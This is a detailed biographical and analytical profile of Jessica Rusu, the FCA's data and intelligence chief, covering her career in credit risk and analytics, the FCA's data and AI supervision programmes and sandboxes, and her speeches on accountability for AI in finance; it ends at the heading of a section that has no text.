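# Jessica Rusu: career, role at the UK Financial Conduct Authority and public views on AI

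## Career before the FCA: credit risk, e-commerce and digital banking

Jessica Rusu is the Chief Data, Information and Intelligence Officer (CDIIO) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. She joined in June 2021 as the first holder of the post and still held it in October 2026, when she gave the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* at Bloomberg's UK Policy Series.

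In her post, Rusu both runs the FCA's own technology, from data science and cyber security to the services in which firms test new products, and speaks for the regulator on how the firms it oversees should use AI. In EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026), she talks about AI agents for the FCA's own checks on transaction reports, and about who is accountable when a customer's AI agent makes a payment. The FCA has decided against an AI rulebook, so firms have to work out how general rules apply to their models. This makes Rusu's views more important, because her speeches and interviews are one place where firms can find out how the regulator interprets those rules.

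The FCA oversees the conduct of more than 50,000 firms. On the Barefoot Innovation Podcast (2023), Rusu described its purpose as protecting consumers from harm, keeping markets safe and holding firms that do business in the UK to certain standards. Much of its regulation is outcomes-based, meaning that a rule sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method. For example, a rule might require that borrowers can afford their loans and let the lender work out how to check, rather than list the documents the lender must collect before making a loan.

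The main example is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Cambridge Spark's *Scaling AI Responsibly* (2026) summarises Rusu's account of those outcomes as fair value, products that meet real needs, and no group shut out of financial services, whether a person or a model takes the decision. A bank that lends by algorithm is therefore responsible for what happens to its borrowers. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business, one of the bank's executives is also accountable for the algorithm.

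### Ford, GE Capital and eBay

Rusu has a degree in Management Science and Information Systems from Penn State University and an MBA from the University of Michigan, and later completed an AI programme at Oxford's Saïd Business School. Management science is the use of mathematics to make business decisions, such as how much to stock or what to charge. Fintech Meetup's *Jessica Rusu*, a speaker biography for a 2026 conference, lists these qualifications. Singapore FinTech Festival and Money20/20 published the same degrees in nearly the same words, and two of the three biographies refer to the firms "we regulate", so all three probably come from a single FCA text. None of them gives dates for the degrees.

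Rusu then worked in statistics and risk management at Ford Motor Company for about ten years, according to a November 2020 interview in The Fintech Times, *Chetwood's Jessica Rusu Explains How AI is Used in Banking*. When the FCA announced Rusu's appointment in 2021, it described the Ford work as credit analytics. Car makers need credit analysts because many customers borrow to buy their cars, often from the maker's own finance company. The analysts study records of past borrowers to find what separated those who repaid from those who did not, then turn the pattern into a rule for deciding whom to lend to and at what rate. In a 2021 DataIQ interview, *Jessica Rusu, Chief Data Officer, Chetwood Financial*, Rusu credited Ford with her first real understanding of technology, customer behaviour and modelling.

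At GE Capital, the finance arm of the industrial group General Electric, Rusu's work shifted from whether one borrower would repay to whether the whole company could survive a bad year. Her title was Head of Stress Testing and Analytics, according to the FCA's *Executive Committee* page. A stress test starts with an imagined scenario, such as unemployment doubling and property prices falling by a fifth. Analysts estimate how many more borrowers would default, add up the losses, and compare the total with the capital the company holds to absorb them. If the losses are larger, the company has to hold more capital or take less risk. The effect of the economy on defaults is hard to estimate because analysts have only a handful of past recessions to work from, and the next one may be different. Rusu told DataIQ that the job gave her a broader grasp of risk and macroeconomic effects, and cited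 the pandemic then under way as the kind of scenario such tests are for.

The dates of Rusu's job at GE Capital are inferred from other dates. In 2021 she spoke of about 20 years in data and analytics, which puts her start at Ford around 2001. me.sh's *Jessica Rusu*, a weak and apparently machine-generated source, gives 2013 as the year she joined eBay. That leaves roughly two years for GE Capital.

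eBay took Rusu out of lending for six years or so. By the end she was Senior Director of Finance & Analytics in Europe and had built the company's advanced analytics and customer insight function there. An online marketplace has a different sort of data from a lender: a borrower produces one application and then a monthly payment, while a shopper leaves a trail of searches, clicks and purchases. Another eBay analytics manager, in DataIQ's *Yigit Gungor, senior manager analytics, eBay* (2021), described the use of that data as tailoring products and deals to buyers and giving sellers analytical tools of their own. Rusu's list of what eBay taught her has less to do with technique. Besides e-commerce and big data, it includes how to get a whole organisation to base decisions on data, and how to build a diverse team.

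Rusu's proudest achievement was a tax product at eBay. Sellers there have to deal with indirect taxes such as value added tax, which they collect from buyers and pass on to the state. Tax authorities can't easily pursue millions of small traders around the world, so they have good reason to want the marketplace's help. Rusu told DataIQ that she led a global compliance project so that sellers could keep trading across borders, built a working relationship with HMRC, the UK tax authority, and released the product in six months. She also said the work set eBay apart from Amazon and Alibaba in its dealings with HMRC. She did not explain in the interview how the product worked. The project was useful preparation for a regulator's technology chief, who has to turn official requirements into software that is workable for firms.

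In May 2026, on Data & AI Mastery's *Governing AI in financial services*, Rusu recommended "T-shaped" skills, meaning depth in one domain and breadth across sectors and functions. Her own depth is in statistics applied to risk. On the Barefoot podcast, she said that working in the car, banking and big-tech industries had taught her what a large transformation requires, including the difficult work of changing an organisation's structure.

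### Chetwood Financial and lending by AI

Rusu became Chief Data Officer of Chetwood Financial in 2020 and, according to me.sh, held the job from March that year until May 2021. Chetwood is a digital bank in North Wales that has operated since 2018. It is one of the newer "challenger" banks that compete with established ones, and it ran on low-cost cloud computing from the start. Some of the work was a response to Covid-19, such as letting customers in difficulty pause their monthly payments without harming their credit records. Chetwood also sold a "reward loan", whose interest rate fell as the borrower's credit score improved. Rusu said no other bank had one.

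The more ambitious project was to change how the bank decided whom to lend to. Banks have long used logistic regression for this. The lender takes a large set of old loans and records what it knew about each borrower at the time of application and whether the borrower later defaulted. A computer then finds the weight for each fact that best fits those outcomes. For a new applicant, the lender multiplies each fact by its weight and adds the results to get a score, *z*. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts the score into a probability of default.

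An illustration, with invented numbers, shows where this goes wrong. Suppose a lender's formula is:

*z* = −2.0 + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past year) + 1.5 × (share of card limit in use) − 0.15 × (years of credit history)

Ana has borrowed for twelve years, missed one payment last year and uses 40% of her card limit. Ben has never borrowed, so every input is zero.

| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
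| Score *z* | −2.4 | −2.0 |
| Probability of default | 8.3% | 11.9% |
| Decision, if the limit is 10% | Accept | Refuse |
| Break-even interest rate | 9.1% | 13.5% |

The lender accepts Ana, who missed a payment, and refuses Ben, who never has. If it priced for the risk instead of refusing, it would have to charge Ben 13.5% to break even on a one-year loan, against 9.1% for Ana. (The break-even rate is *p*/(1 − *p*), assuming that a default loses the whole loan and ignoring other costs.)

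Ben is what lenders call a thin-file customer. Credit bureaus such as Equifax and Experian hold little or no information on him, so his score mostly reflects missing data. The lender's own records may not help much either, because if it has usually refused people like Ben, it hasn't seen which of them would have repaid. Some banks pass such cases to a member of staff. Rusu told The Fintech Times that she hoped more sophisticated AI models would let Chetwood decide them automatically at the outset. She described the aim as charging accurately for risk, neither too much nor too little.

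A machine-learning model can vary the weight it gives one fact depending on the others. A common type does this by combining hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the trees before it. A missing credit history might count heavily against an applicant with an erratic income but hardly at all against one who has paid rent on time for five years. An analyst can add that combination to a regression by hand, but has to think of it first. Suppose such a model, with access to Ben's bank account, puts his chance of default at 5%. The lender now accepts him, and its break-even rate drops to 5.3%. The old price would have overcharged him by about eight percentage points.

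However, much of that improvement comes from the bank-account data, which a regression could also use. Rusu spoke of new algorithms and "more innovative sources of information" together, so it is hard to tell how much she expected from each. She didn't name the algorithms or the new sources in either interview. A flexible model can also mistake chance patterns for real ones, and this risk is greatest when there are few past cases, as with thin files.

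The other drawback is that the reasons for a decision are harder to see. With the regression, Ben's refusal is easy to explain. His lack of history puts him 1.8 points behind Ana, which outweighs the 1.4 points that her missed payment and card balance add to her score. A model made of hundreds of trees gives no such breakdown. Ben needs the reasons if he wants to correct a mistake in his record or find out what to change before applying again. The lender needs them too, because a model may use postcode, for example, as a stand-in for ethnicity, which it should not consider. In the United States, lenders must give refused applicants the reasons. In its white paper *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, the US research group FinRegLab tested how well diagnostic tools supply them.

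"Explainable AI" means models, or methods applied to models, that show which inputs drove a decision. One approach varies an input and measures how much the prediction changes. This describes the model's behaviour but doesn't show whether the prediction was right, and two methods can rank the same inputs differently. Rusu told DataIQ in 2021 that she was building credit decisions at Chetwood on "explainable AI" models, which she contrasted with the regression-based models that banks had used for decades. The contrast is a little odd, since simple regressions are among the easiest models to explain. Presumably Chetwood wanted the accuracy of machine learning while still being able to give reasons for its decisions. Rusu still held to the principle of explainability in 2026, when she told Cambridge Spark that a firm whose model harms customers cannot use the excuse that it was a black box.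 She also drew on her credit experience in evidence to Parliament.

It is unknown how well the Chetwood models worked. In both interviews, Rusu described them as something the bank was still building. Later biographies describe them as in use. The UK government's page *Jessica Rusu*, for her board seat at Companies House, credits her with having "spearheaded the use of AI models for consumer lending", and according to me.sh, explainable models were in place for both loans and credit cards. Neither gives approval rates, default rates or prices from before and after the change, and no independent measure of the results was found. The idea that AI widened access to credit at Chetwood is therefore based on what Rusu hoped it would do.

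Rusu was also asked in 2020 whether data was more useful to challengers than to traditional banks. She said it was important to all of them, but predicted "a lot more entrenched hesitation" at larger banks about replacing logistic regression with machine learning in the models that approve new loans. She did not give reasons, but several are plausible. A large bank knows how its old model behaved in the last recession, has staff and procedures built around it, and stands to lose more if the replacement fails. Chetwood had been open for two years and had much less to replace. The prediction also suited Rusu's position as an executive at a challenger bank. Two years later, in *How to Avoid the Risk Mechanic Syndrome in Machine Learning*, Rossi (2022) described complex machine-learning risk models as a trend at financial institutions and worried that critical thinking was suffering as a result.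 So the hesitation had not held back the industry as a whole.

Rusu also predicted in that interview that the pandemic would speed the move from high-street branches to fully digital banks like Chetwood. She did not stay at Chetwood long after that. Shearman & Sterling's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Makes Four Appointments to Executive Team* (2021) reports that her move to the FCA was announced on 25 February 2021.

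## The post of Chief Data, Information and Intelligence Officer

Nikhil Rathi became chief executive of the FCA in October 2020 and began to reorganise it. That December it merged its two supervision divisions with its policy and competition staff. In February 2021 the FCA announced the appointments of Rusu and three other executives. Rusu's job was to change how the FCA used data and intelligence to oversee firms. She would also handle its relations with big technology companies, fintech firms and data scientists.

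Rusu said on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast that Rathi had come up with the post himself because he wanted the FCA to use data to prevent problems. The FCA had recently failed to do that with London Capital & Finance, an investment firm that collapsed owing its bondholders about £237 million. The Gloster Review of 2020 examined how the FCA had supervised the firm. In a speech on the FCA's website, Rathi promised to strengthen the financial accounting skills that the review had identified, then said the FCA must build a "best-in-class system for data". He welcomed Rusu's knowledge of AI and her background in big tech and fintech. Big tech was also moving into finance, and by his count it offered more than 40 mainstream financial products, up from half a dozen a few years before.

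Rusu sits on the FCA's Executive Committee, which the FCA describes as its most senior executive decision-making body. Some press reports call her a member of the FCA's board, but the board is separate, and neither the appointment notice nor her government biography, *Jessica Rusu*, mentions a place on it. The biography does list a board role at the Payment Systems Regulator, a subsidiary of the FCA, which may explain the confusion.

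The post was narrower at first because the 2021 plan made Stephanie Cohen, the new chief operating officer, responsible for systems and infrastructure. When Rusu arrived, the FCA had innovation teams, data science units and a separate technology division, which she set about combining. By February 2022, in *FCA Approach to Innovation & SupTech* (2022), she was speaking for a single Data, Technology and Innovation division. (SupTech is technology for supervisors.) Combining the teams makes practical sense because supervisors can't use a data scientist's model for spotting suspicious firms until engineers connect it to the supervisors' case-handling system. Rusu's biography now lists technology infrastructure, regulatory systems and digital intelligence among her responsibilities.

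In 2023 Rusu said the division had grown from about 350 to about 450 people. Two directors reported to her, one for technology and one for data and innovation, with ten heads of department below them. The division had engineers in London, Leeds and Edinburgh. In October 2025 she told MPs that she had doubled her team in four years, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Doubling from 350 would give about 700, but she gave no headcount and may have been counting a different group.

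Shortly before the pandemic, and before Rusu took the post, the FCA had moved from its own data centre to the cloud, meaning computers and storage rented from outside companies. Rusu said the move made data cheaper to store and systems easier to connect, but it was "not a magic bean", because engineers still had to replace the old applications.

The Regulatory Sandbox, in which firms test new products under FCA supervision, is older still and grew out of a 2014 programme called Project Innovate. In *Harnessing AI and technology to deliver the FCA's 2025 strategic priorities* (2025), Rusu said that 69 firms applied for the first cohort in 2016, that the FCA accepted 24 and that 18 went on to test. Her changes to the sandbox were smaller. The FCA made it "always on", so that firms could use it when it suited them, and in 2025 promised each participant a case officer to help with its application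 for authorisation.

### From a firm's return to a supervisor's screen

Firms regularly send the FCA standard forms, called returns, on matters such as their finances and sales. They file these through RegData, an online system that replaced Gabriel. RegData also collects returns for the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound. In March 2025 the FCA opened MyFCA, a portal where firms can submit data, pay fees and deal with most other routine business.

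Markets produce far more data than regulatory returns do. In *Drivers of change in the financial services industry* (2021), a speech five months into the job, Rusu said the FCA's order-book data, its record of trading activity, came to nearly 100 billion pieces. By the time of *AI for growth* (2025), the FCA's "data lake", which stores data from many sources, was taking in around a billion trading records a day. If the units are comparable, an amount equal to the whole 2021 collection would arrive in little more than three months at that rate.

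The FCA then has to link its records. One person might appear in one system as the director of a failed broker, in another as the subject of complaints, and in a third as an applicant to run a new firm. Rusu's "single view" connects what the FCA holds on firms, other entities and individuals, so that authorisation, supervision and enforcement staff work from the same information. One use is to catch "phoenixing", where someone closes a firm that is in trouble and reappears with a new one. Matching records is error-prone because names change and different people share them. The FCA can therefore miss a case of phoenixing, or delay an innocent applicant because of a false match. Rusu has not said how often either happens.

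Joined records show a supervisor only what has already happened, so Rusu also wanted the FCA to predict problems by defining and coding "paths to harm", the behaviours and events that tend to lead to consumer harm or a market that doesn't work. Her examples were conditions that tempt firms into aggressive selling, and the tactics a fraudulent seller uses before setting up a bogus investment scheme. A coded path might flag a firm whose sales commissions, complaints and sales to elderly customers all rise within six months, although each increase could be innocent on its own.

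Serious harm is rare, so even a fairly accurate rule will mostly flag firms that aren't heading for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 50,000 firms are heading for serious harm, and that a rule catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging only 2% of the rest. It would flag 1,078 firms, and about one in 13 would be a real case. Supervisors can't investigate a thousand firms at once, so the order in which they take the cases matters nearly as much as the rule.

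For this, Rusu planned to have software learn from supervisors' past decisions and recommend which cases should come first. That would make the ranking consistent but also carry over the supervisors' blind spots. If they have rarely looked at a certain kind of firm, the records hold few examples of it going wrong, and the software will tend to rank it low. Lenders have the same problem with the kinds of applicants they have always refused, because they have no record of whether those applicants would have repaid.

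Rusu called the whole design the "digital unified intelligence environment". In 2021 she described it as a set of connected modules, from data collection to "algorithms which trigger interventions". Some of it was working by 2023. Supervisors had dashboards showing risk indicators and past information for their portfolios of firms. An upgrade to the case system let them see enforcement data without phoning the enforcement team, and on the day of the Barefoot interview a director in supervision had emailed Rusu to say how much time this saved. The FCA was also using the results of earlier supervision to identify financial advisers likely to give poor advice.

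The part that learns from decisions was still one of the "big visions" in 2023. Rusu's speeches of April, June and July 2025 don't mention the environment by name, though they describe things that would belong to it, such as the data lake and AI that helps staff manage cases. The FCA seems to have built useful pieces of the plan, but this record doesn't show that the plan is complete, because Rusu doesn't say in those speeches that coded paths to harm now trigger interventions.

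The evidence that the programme has reduced harm is thin. Rusu reported that the FCA issued more than 2,240 alerts about unauthorised businesses in 2024 and that advanced analytics helped to identify them. This count does not show how many alerts the FCA would have issued anyway, or how many people they saved from losing money. In 2021 she cited insurers that were slow to pay claims during the pandemic. The FCA's tools for following social media had picked up the problem, and its legal action won businesses more than £750 million. But the FCA brought that case in 2020, before Rusu joined, and newspapers were already reporting the disputes.

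### The FCA's own use of AI

The FCA's early uses of AI mostly involved processing large amounts of text. In 2023 Rusu described software that sorts social media posts or chat messages by subject, so that an investigator who suspects a firm of wrongdoing can check how often the subject comes up. Nathalie Lowe, her chief of staff, had worked on a trial that used AI to scan the many responses the FCA receives to policy consultations.

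By April 2025, the FCA was using some of its AI to deal with the public. A voice bot asked callers what they needed and directed them to the FCA, the Financial Ombudsman Service (which settles complaints) or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (which pays customers of failed firms). Another system gave the FCA's contact centre staff relevant information during calls. The FCA was also experimenting with large language models to extract facts from firms' documents, while its staff judged what those facts meant. Staff who rely on a model's summary can still miss an important fact if the model leaves it out.

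Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* describes the FCA's programme for 2026/27, which includes a tool to speed up authorisations and generative AI to review documents. People will still make the decisions.

The FCA's plans then became more ambitious. In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi said the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where banks, funds and other professionals trade. In October, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*, the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator" that would use AI to automate more supervision and step in sooner.

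Rusu's most specific example that month was the use of agents and automation to supervise the transaction reports of about 9,000 smaller wholesale firms, according to EconoTimes, a weak source but the most detailed one on this point. A transaction report records who traded what, when and at what price, and regulators use such reports to look for insider dealing. If someone buys a company's shares two days before a takeover bid, an analyst has to find out what else that person traded and whether they had any link to the deal. An agent could gather that material before the analyst opens the case. Rusu said automation should free supervisors for complex work, but EconoTimes doesn't explain which steps the "market first responder agent" carries out or how often it is wrong.

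The FCA was hiring for two senior posts in this work at the time, and hundreds of people applied. One post covered research on agents and model governance, and the other involved leading about 70 people in technology security. A few days later, EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reported that Rathi was considering using agents to help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while leaving the difficult judgements to specialists.

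### The Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing

The FCA runs its AI services for firms under the name AI Lab. Rusu announced the lab on 17 October 2024, as Baxter reported in *FCA to support firms to overcome challenges in implementing AI*. In *Supercharging the digital sandbox* (2025), however, she dated its launch to January 2025. Parts of the lab are for discussion: a two-day "sprint" with industry, a channel for views on policy, and an online collection of examples. Firms can test AI in two other services, which suit different stages of development.

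| | Supercharged Sandbox | AI Live Testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the firm brings | An early idea that it wants to build and try | A working AI system that it wants to put on the market |
| What the firm receives | Computing power, Nvidia software, data and training | Help from the FCA while it tests the system |
| Applications by October 2025 | More than 132 | About 50 |
| Next intake | Opened to applicants in May 2026 | Eight entrants named in April 2026 |

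The sandbox is meant for firms without their own AI infrastructure. A start-up with an idea for detecting fraud needs powerful chips to train a model and examples of fraud to train it on. Banks can't simply hand over their customers' records, so the FCA supplies synthetic data, which are artificial records made to resemble real ones, including typical patterns of fraud. The start-up still has to test its model on real customers, because synthetic records contain only the patterns their makers knew to include. NayaOne, a technology company, hosts the service, and the chipmaker Nvidia contributes tools and training. Nvidia could benefit too, because start-ups that learn on its software may keep using it.

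AI Live Testing is for a later stage, when a firm has a working system but is unsure about releasing it. Rusu gave MPs the example of a firm that wanted to turn a typed chatbot into one that holds a conversation. During testing the firm would add limits so that the bot declines to advise customers on their personal situation. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, asked whether the FCA would see each step in full, given how commercially sensitive a model can be. Rusu replied that firms should have no problem sharing that information. She said both services let the FCA follow a project from the choice of data to its use, and see where the risks are. In return the firm gets "regulatory comfort". Rusu did not define the phrase, and it falls short of a promise that the FCA will not act if customers are harmed.

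In *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* (2026), Rusu named the second group for Live Testing: Barclays, GoCardless, Experian, UBS, Palindrome, Aereve, Co-Adjute and Lloyds with its subsidiary Scottish Widows. Their projects included payments by AI agents, financial advice and credit scores. Most of the well-known companies are large enough to afford to test AI without help, so they presumably want the FCA's opinion.

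Rusu told MPs that she had kept acceptance rates at about 30% for four years, which would mean roughly 40 places in the sandbox and 15 in Live Testing from the 2025 applications. She said this was purely a matter of quality, but if so, the rate would probably vary as applications rose. She also said that the original Regulatory Sandbox had received more than 2,000 applications and supported close to 200 firms since it began, or about 10%, which is hard to reconcile with 30%. Some accepted firms may have dropped out before testing, as six did in the first cohort, but that would explain only part of the gap.

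Rusu said in April 2026 that firms credited the lab with cutting their development time from a year to three months. She didn't say how many firms reported this. The FCA had picked them for the quality of their applications, so they might have moved quickly without the lab. She had promised MPs showcase events at which the industry could see what firms tested and how it worked. The FCA had also said it would draw on the lab for examples of good and poor practice, and in October 2026 it published examples of how its existing rules apply to AI. These help other firms with the rules but don't replace figures on how the tested systems performed.

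### Scrutiny and cost

In October 2025 the Treasury Committee questioned Rusu about the FCA's capacity, which outsiders had rarely done. John Grady, a committee member, asked whether the FCA could keep up with the demand for testing. Rusu said it had kept up, and had doubled the number of firms it could take. Bobby Dean, another member, had heard from fintech companies that the sandbox used to be easier to get into, and asked whether more money would let more of them in. "Not necessarily," she replied, citing the need for strong applications. She also said that every FCA employee had received AI training, but did not say what it covered.

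John Glen asked how realistic a home-grown alternative to the big American cloud companies was. Rusu had no answer, but said that as a technology chief she would rather spread the work across suppliers so that another can take over if one fails, even though using a single supplier may be cheaper. She had also joined discussions at Downing Street, and with Nvidia, about a British-based AI sandbox for the whole economy.

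In 2021 Rusu spoke of "a huge investment" in the FCA's data capabilities but gave no figure, and her 2025 speeches on the testing services don't give the terms of the arrangement with Nvidia. This makes it difficult to establish what the programme has cost, or to judge whether it has been good value for the firms whose fees fund the FCA.

### Other board roles

As of January 2026, Rusu's government biography also listed three roles outside the FCA's executive, without start dates. She is a non-executive director of Companies House, the UK's register of companies and their directors, where she focuses on AI and digital transformation. This is closely related to her FCA work, because the register is an obvious place to look for phoenix firms. She has a similar role at Cambridge University Press and Assessment, the university's publishing and examinations arm. Her third role, at the Payment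 Systems Regulator, may not last, because the government announced in March 2025 that it would abolish that body and move most of its work into the FCA.

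## Speeches on data and AI, 2021 to 2024

In her first months at the FCA, Rusu spoke mainly about the regulator's own data. Her November 2021 speech to chief data officers was mostly about the FCA's systems for finding harm early, with only a short passage on AI. In that passage she listed privacy, transparency, manipulation and bias as people's worries about AI. She then asked how firms should use "alternative data" (information they haven't traditionally relied on), how existing standards should adapt, and how to address bias. She left these questions open and said the FCA was working through them with industry and outside experts. A year later she was giving whole speeches on AI, and on the question of standards she was leaning towards the view that most of the rules firms needed already existed.

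The FCA publishes these speeches with a note that the text is a draft and may differ from what Rusu said. The differences may be small, since a line from the 2021 draft, that a data-driven industry needs a data-led regulator, appears almost unchanged in the transcript of her February 2022 talk. It is harder to infer Rusu's own views from the speeches, because she speaks for the FCA. An executive who disagreed with its AI policy would be unlikely to say so at a conference, so her support for the policy is weak evidence of what she would think in another job. Her interest in explainable models is probably her own, since she was building them at Chetwood before she joined the FCA. In one sentence of *Building a digital regulator* (April 2022), Rusu spoke both "as a practitioner" who knew of tools that explain black box models and "as a regulator" who wanted firms to use AI without harming consumers.

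Rusu also used that speech to launch Innovation Pathways, a service that gives firms with new business models tailored guidance on the rules. In June 2022, in a speech in Amsterdam, she asked whether the industry could see regulation as a partner. Her example was a two-day "CryptoSprint", at which about 100 people from universities, regulators, technology and finance discussed how to regulate crypto before the FCA settled its policy. This is a sensible way to learn about a new market, but her list of participants didn't include consumer groups. As evidence that the FCA's help works, she said that 92% of firms in the Regulatory Sandbox went on to be authorised, and that they raised 15% more investment than other firms. As with the AI Lab, the FCA had selected the firms, which may explain part of their success.

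### "Moving from fear to trust"

In *AI: Moving from fear to trust*, a speech delivered on 9 November 2022, Rusu argued that people would trust AI in finance if firms governed it well, and that many of the necessary rules were in place. She began with the story of Matthew, a former advertising man whose start-up had built a tool that read viewers' emotions and changed a video as they watched. He could have sold it to marketers, or to politicians who wanted to adjust their promises to each voter. After months of home-schooling his twin daughters in the pandemic, he used it for maths lessons that became easier or harder depending on how the child reacted. Rusu concluded that people can use the same technology for "good" or for "greed". But Matthew made the good choice without any governance, so the story mostly shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on inventors to choose well on their own.

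Rusu drew a calmer picture of AI in finance from the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), which reported a survey the Bank had run with the FCA. Among responding firms, 72% were using or developing machine learning, and they rated the risks as low to medium. Their main concern for consumers was biased or unrepresentative data, and for themselves it was being unable to explain what a model did.

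The 72% comes from a small and uneven sample. The two regulators sent the questionnaire to 168 firms and got 71 replies, 51 of which reported using machine learning. Only 21% of the firms approached by the FCA replied, compared with 70% of those approached by the Bank, and no small fintech firms or start-ups did. The share among all 168 firms would be 30% if none of those that didn't reply used machine learning, and 88% if all of them did. The Bank of England warned readers not to treat the results as representative of the industry. Rusu also said that the trend was expected to "more than triple" in three years. A share of 72% can't triple, but firms had predicted that the median number of applications would rise about 3.5 times.

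Rusu left out a result that was awkward for the FCA. Almost half the firms said the regulators' rules constrained their use of machine learning, although only 5% called the constraint large. A quarter blamed a lack of clarity in the existing rules. That is a predictable drawback of outcomes-based regulation, since a firm that can choose its own method can't be sure the regulator will accept it.

In the practical part of the speech, Rusu discussed how models go wrong. As an example of sample bias, she said that if she trained an algorithm to choose data engineers using only past applicants, she might not get the diversity she wanted. Developers can add more bias through the inputs and settings they choose during training. A model can also get worse after its release because of data drift, which happens when conditions no longer match the data it was trained on. For example, a loan model trained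 when interest rates were 1% may misjudge borrowers when rates reach 5%. Rusu noted that the US Federal Reserve had warned banks about the misuse of models in 2011, and said the same risks remained in 2022. If so, firms can build on their existing checks, but they have to keep running them after the model goes live.

### Who is accountable when a model causes harm

Rusu ended the speech with an argument about accountability, under the heading "Machines don't have agency, humans do". With the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

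1. When a model harms a customer, someone should be accountable.
2. An AI system can't be, because it is not an agent that can bear responsibility.
3. A firm and its named managers can be.
4. Existing rules, especially the Senior Managers Regime, already make them accountable for the firm's business, whatever technology it uses.
5. So those rules should apply to AI.

Rusu gave little support for the claim that AI systems aren't agents. She argued that treating them as agents might let firms escape accountability, which is a reason to avoid the idea but not evidence that it is false. The case for holding firms accountable doesn't depend on that claim, because a bank has to answer for what its employees do at work even though they are agents. The FCA could treat software the same way, however independently the software acts. It also has a practical reason to hold firms responsible, because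 it can fine a firm or ban a manager, and neither penalty would mean anything to a model.

The conclusion is modest, because existing rules can apply to AI without being sufficient for it. The FCA and the Bank had just published a discussion paper on whether those rules were sufficient, and Rusu encouraged people to respond. In the 2022 survey, only 35% of firms listed roles under the Senior Managers Regime among the ways they governed machine learning. The regime applied to the firms it covered whether or not they listed it, but many of them evidently didn't think of it as a rule about AI.

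The case is harder when a firm buys a model from an outside supplier, but in October 2023 Rusu said explicitly that firms remain responsible for the services they outsource. By her argument, a small lender that buys a credit-scoring model from a software company would be responsible if the model rejected reliable borrowers from certain postcodes, even if the company kept the model's workings secret. This is good for the borrower, who can complain to the lender and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, without having to find out who built the model.

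It is less obvious which manager is accountable. The FCA's *AI Update* of April 2024, which has a foreword signed by Rusu, explains who is accountable at banks, insurers and the FCA-regulated firms under the fullest version of the regime. At these firms, the head of operations normally answers for technology and the chief risk officer for risk controls. If AI is used in lending, the senior manager who covers lending is also responsible for it. Smaller firms don't have the same set of roles. Their senior managers have written statements of what they are responsible for, and must take "reasonable steps" to control it.

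If a lender can't inspect how a model works, its reasonable steps would mostly be to test it from outside. It could submit the same 1,000 applications twice, changing only the postcodes. If the model refuses 100 the first time and 160 the second, the lender should find out why before using it. It could also monitor refusals and defaults after launch, and insist that the supplier tell it about any changes to the model. But the lender will find only the faults it thinks to test for, and it can't check the supplier's training data. It also may not get the contract it wants. The FCA was concerned that big technology companies could offer their services to financial firms on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis.

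In 2022, a few firms told the Bank of England that they weren't sure what kind of model they were using, because a supplier had built it. Firms used black-box tests in fewer than half the cases they described.

Rusu's argument therefore settles who must put things right and gives the lender a reason to avoid suppliers that won't explain their products, but it doesn't give the lender the information it needs to prevent the harm. A manager who took every reasonable step would have complied with the conduct rule even though customers suffered. Responsibility can also be unclear inside the firm. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84% of firms in the regulators' next survey had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but most reported three or more accountable people or bodies. Each might assume that another had tested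 the model.

### The Oxo Tower and the case for outcomes

Rusu next spoke about AI on 24 January 2023 at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In the speech, *Building better foundations in AI*, she argued that regulators should develop AI rules together with the people affected. She illustrated this with the Oxo Tower in London. In the 1920s, planners prohibited the makers of Oxo stock cubes from putting illuminated advertisements on their building, so the architect designed windows in the shape of a circle, a cross and a circle.

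Rusu took this as a lesson in unintended consequences and concluded that regulators need collaboration and a focus on outcomes. The story supports the focus on outcomes, because a rule against advertising on the skyline by any means would have covered the windows. But someone would have had to decide whether a round window was an advertisement, and the architect couldn't have been sure of the decision before building it. The case for collaboration is weaker here, because the company and the planners wanted opposite things and talking wouldn't have changed that.

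She also argued that diverse teams build better AI. She cited the Turing Institute's finding that women made up only 22% of data and AI professionals in the UK, and its concern that this feeds bias into machine-learning systems. The 22% figure doesn't show that any particular model is biased. In Rusu's hiring example, the bias came from the records of past applicants, and a mixed team using the same records would get the same result unless someone noticed the problem. A mixed team would plausibly be more likely to notice it, but she offered no evidence on how much difference this makes.

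Rusu made the case for outcomes again, in less polished form, on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast later that year. She said she had learned a lot from the FCA's lawyers and policy writers, who "think in a different way", and that they had come to agree that each decision needs evidence. She advised starting with the result the regulator wants and working back from it. Her comments suggest that her views on regulation developed partly at the FCA, which makes them even harder to separate from the institution's.

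A UK Parliament transcript lists Rusu as a witness at a Commons committee hearing on AI governance on 25 October 2023. At that hearing, the MP Dawn Butler put it to the communications regulator Ofcom that by the time a regulator sees a bad outcome, the harm has already happened. This objection applies equally to the FCA. The Consumer Duty partly meets it by requiring firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, so a bank has to think about what its model might do before releasing it. Failures are harder to foresee with a new kind of model.

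### The coin speech

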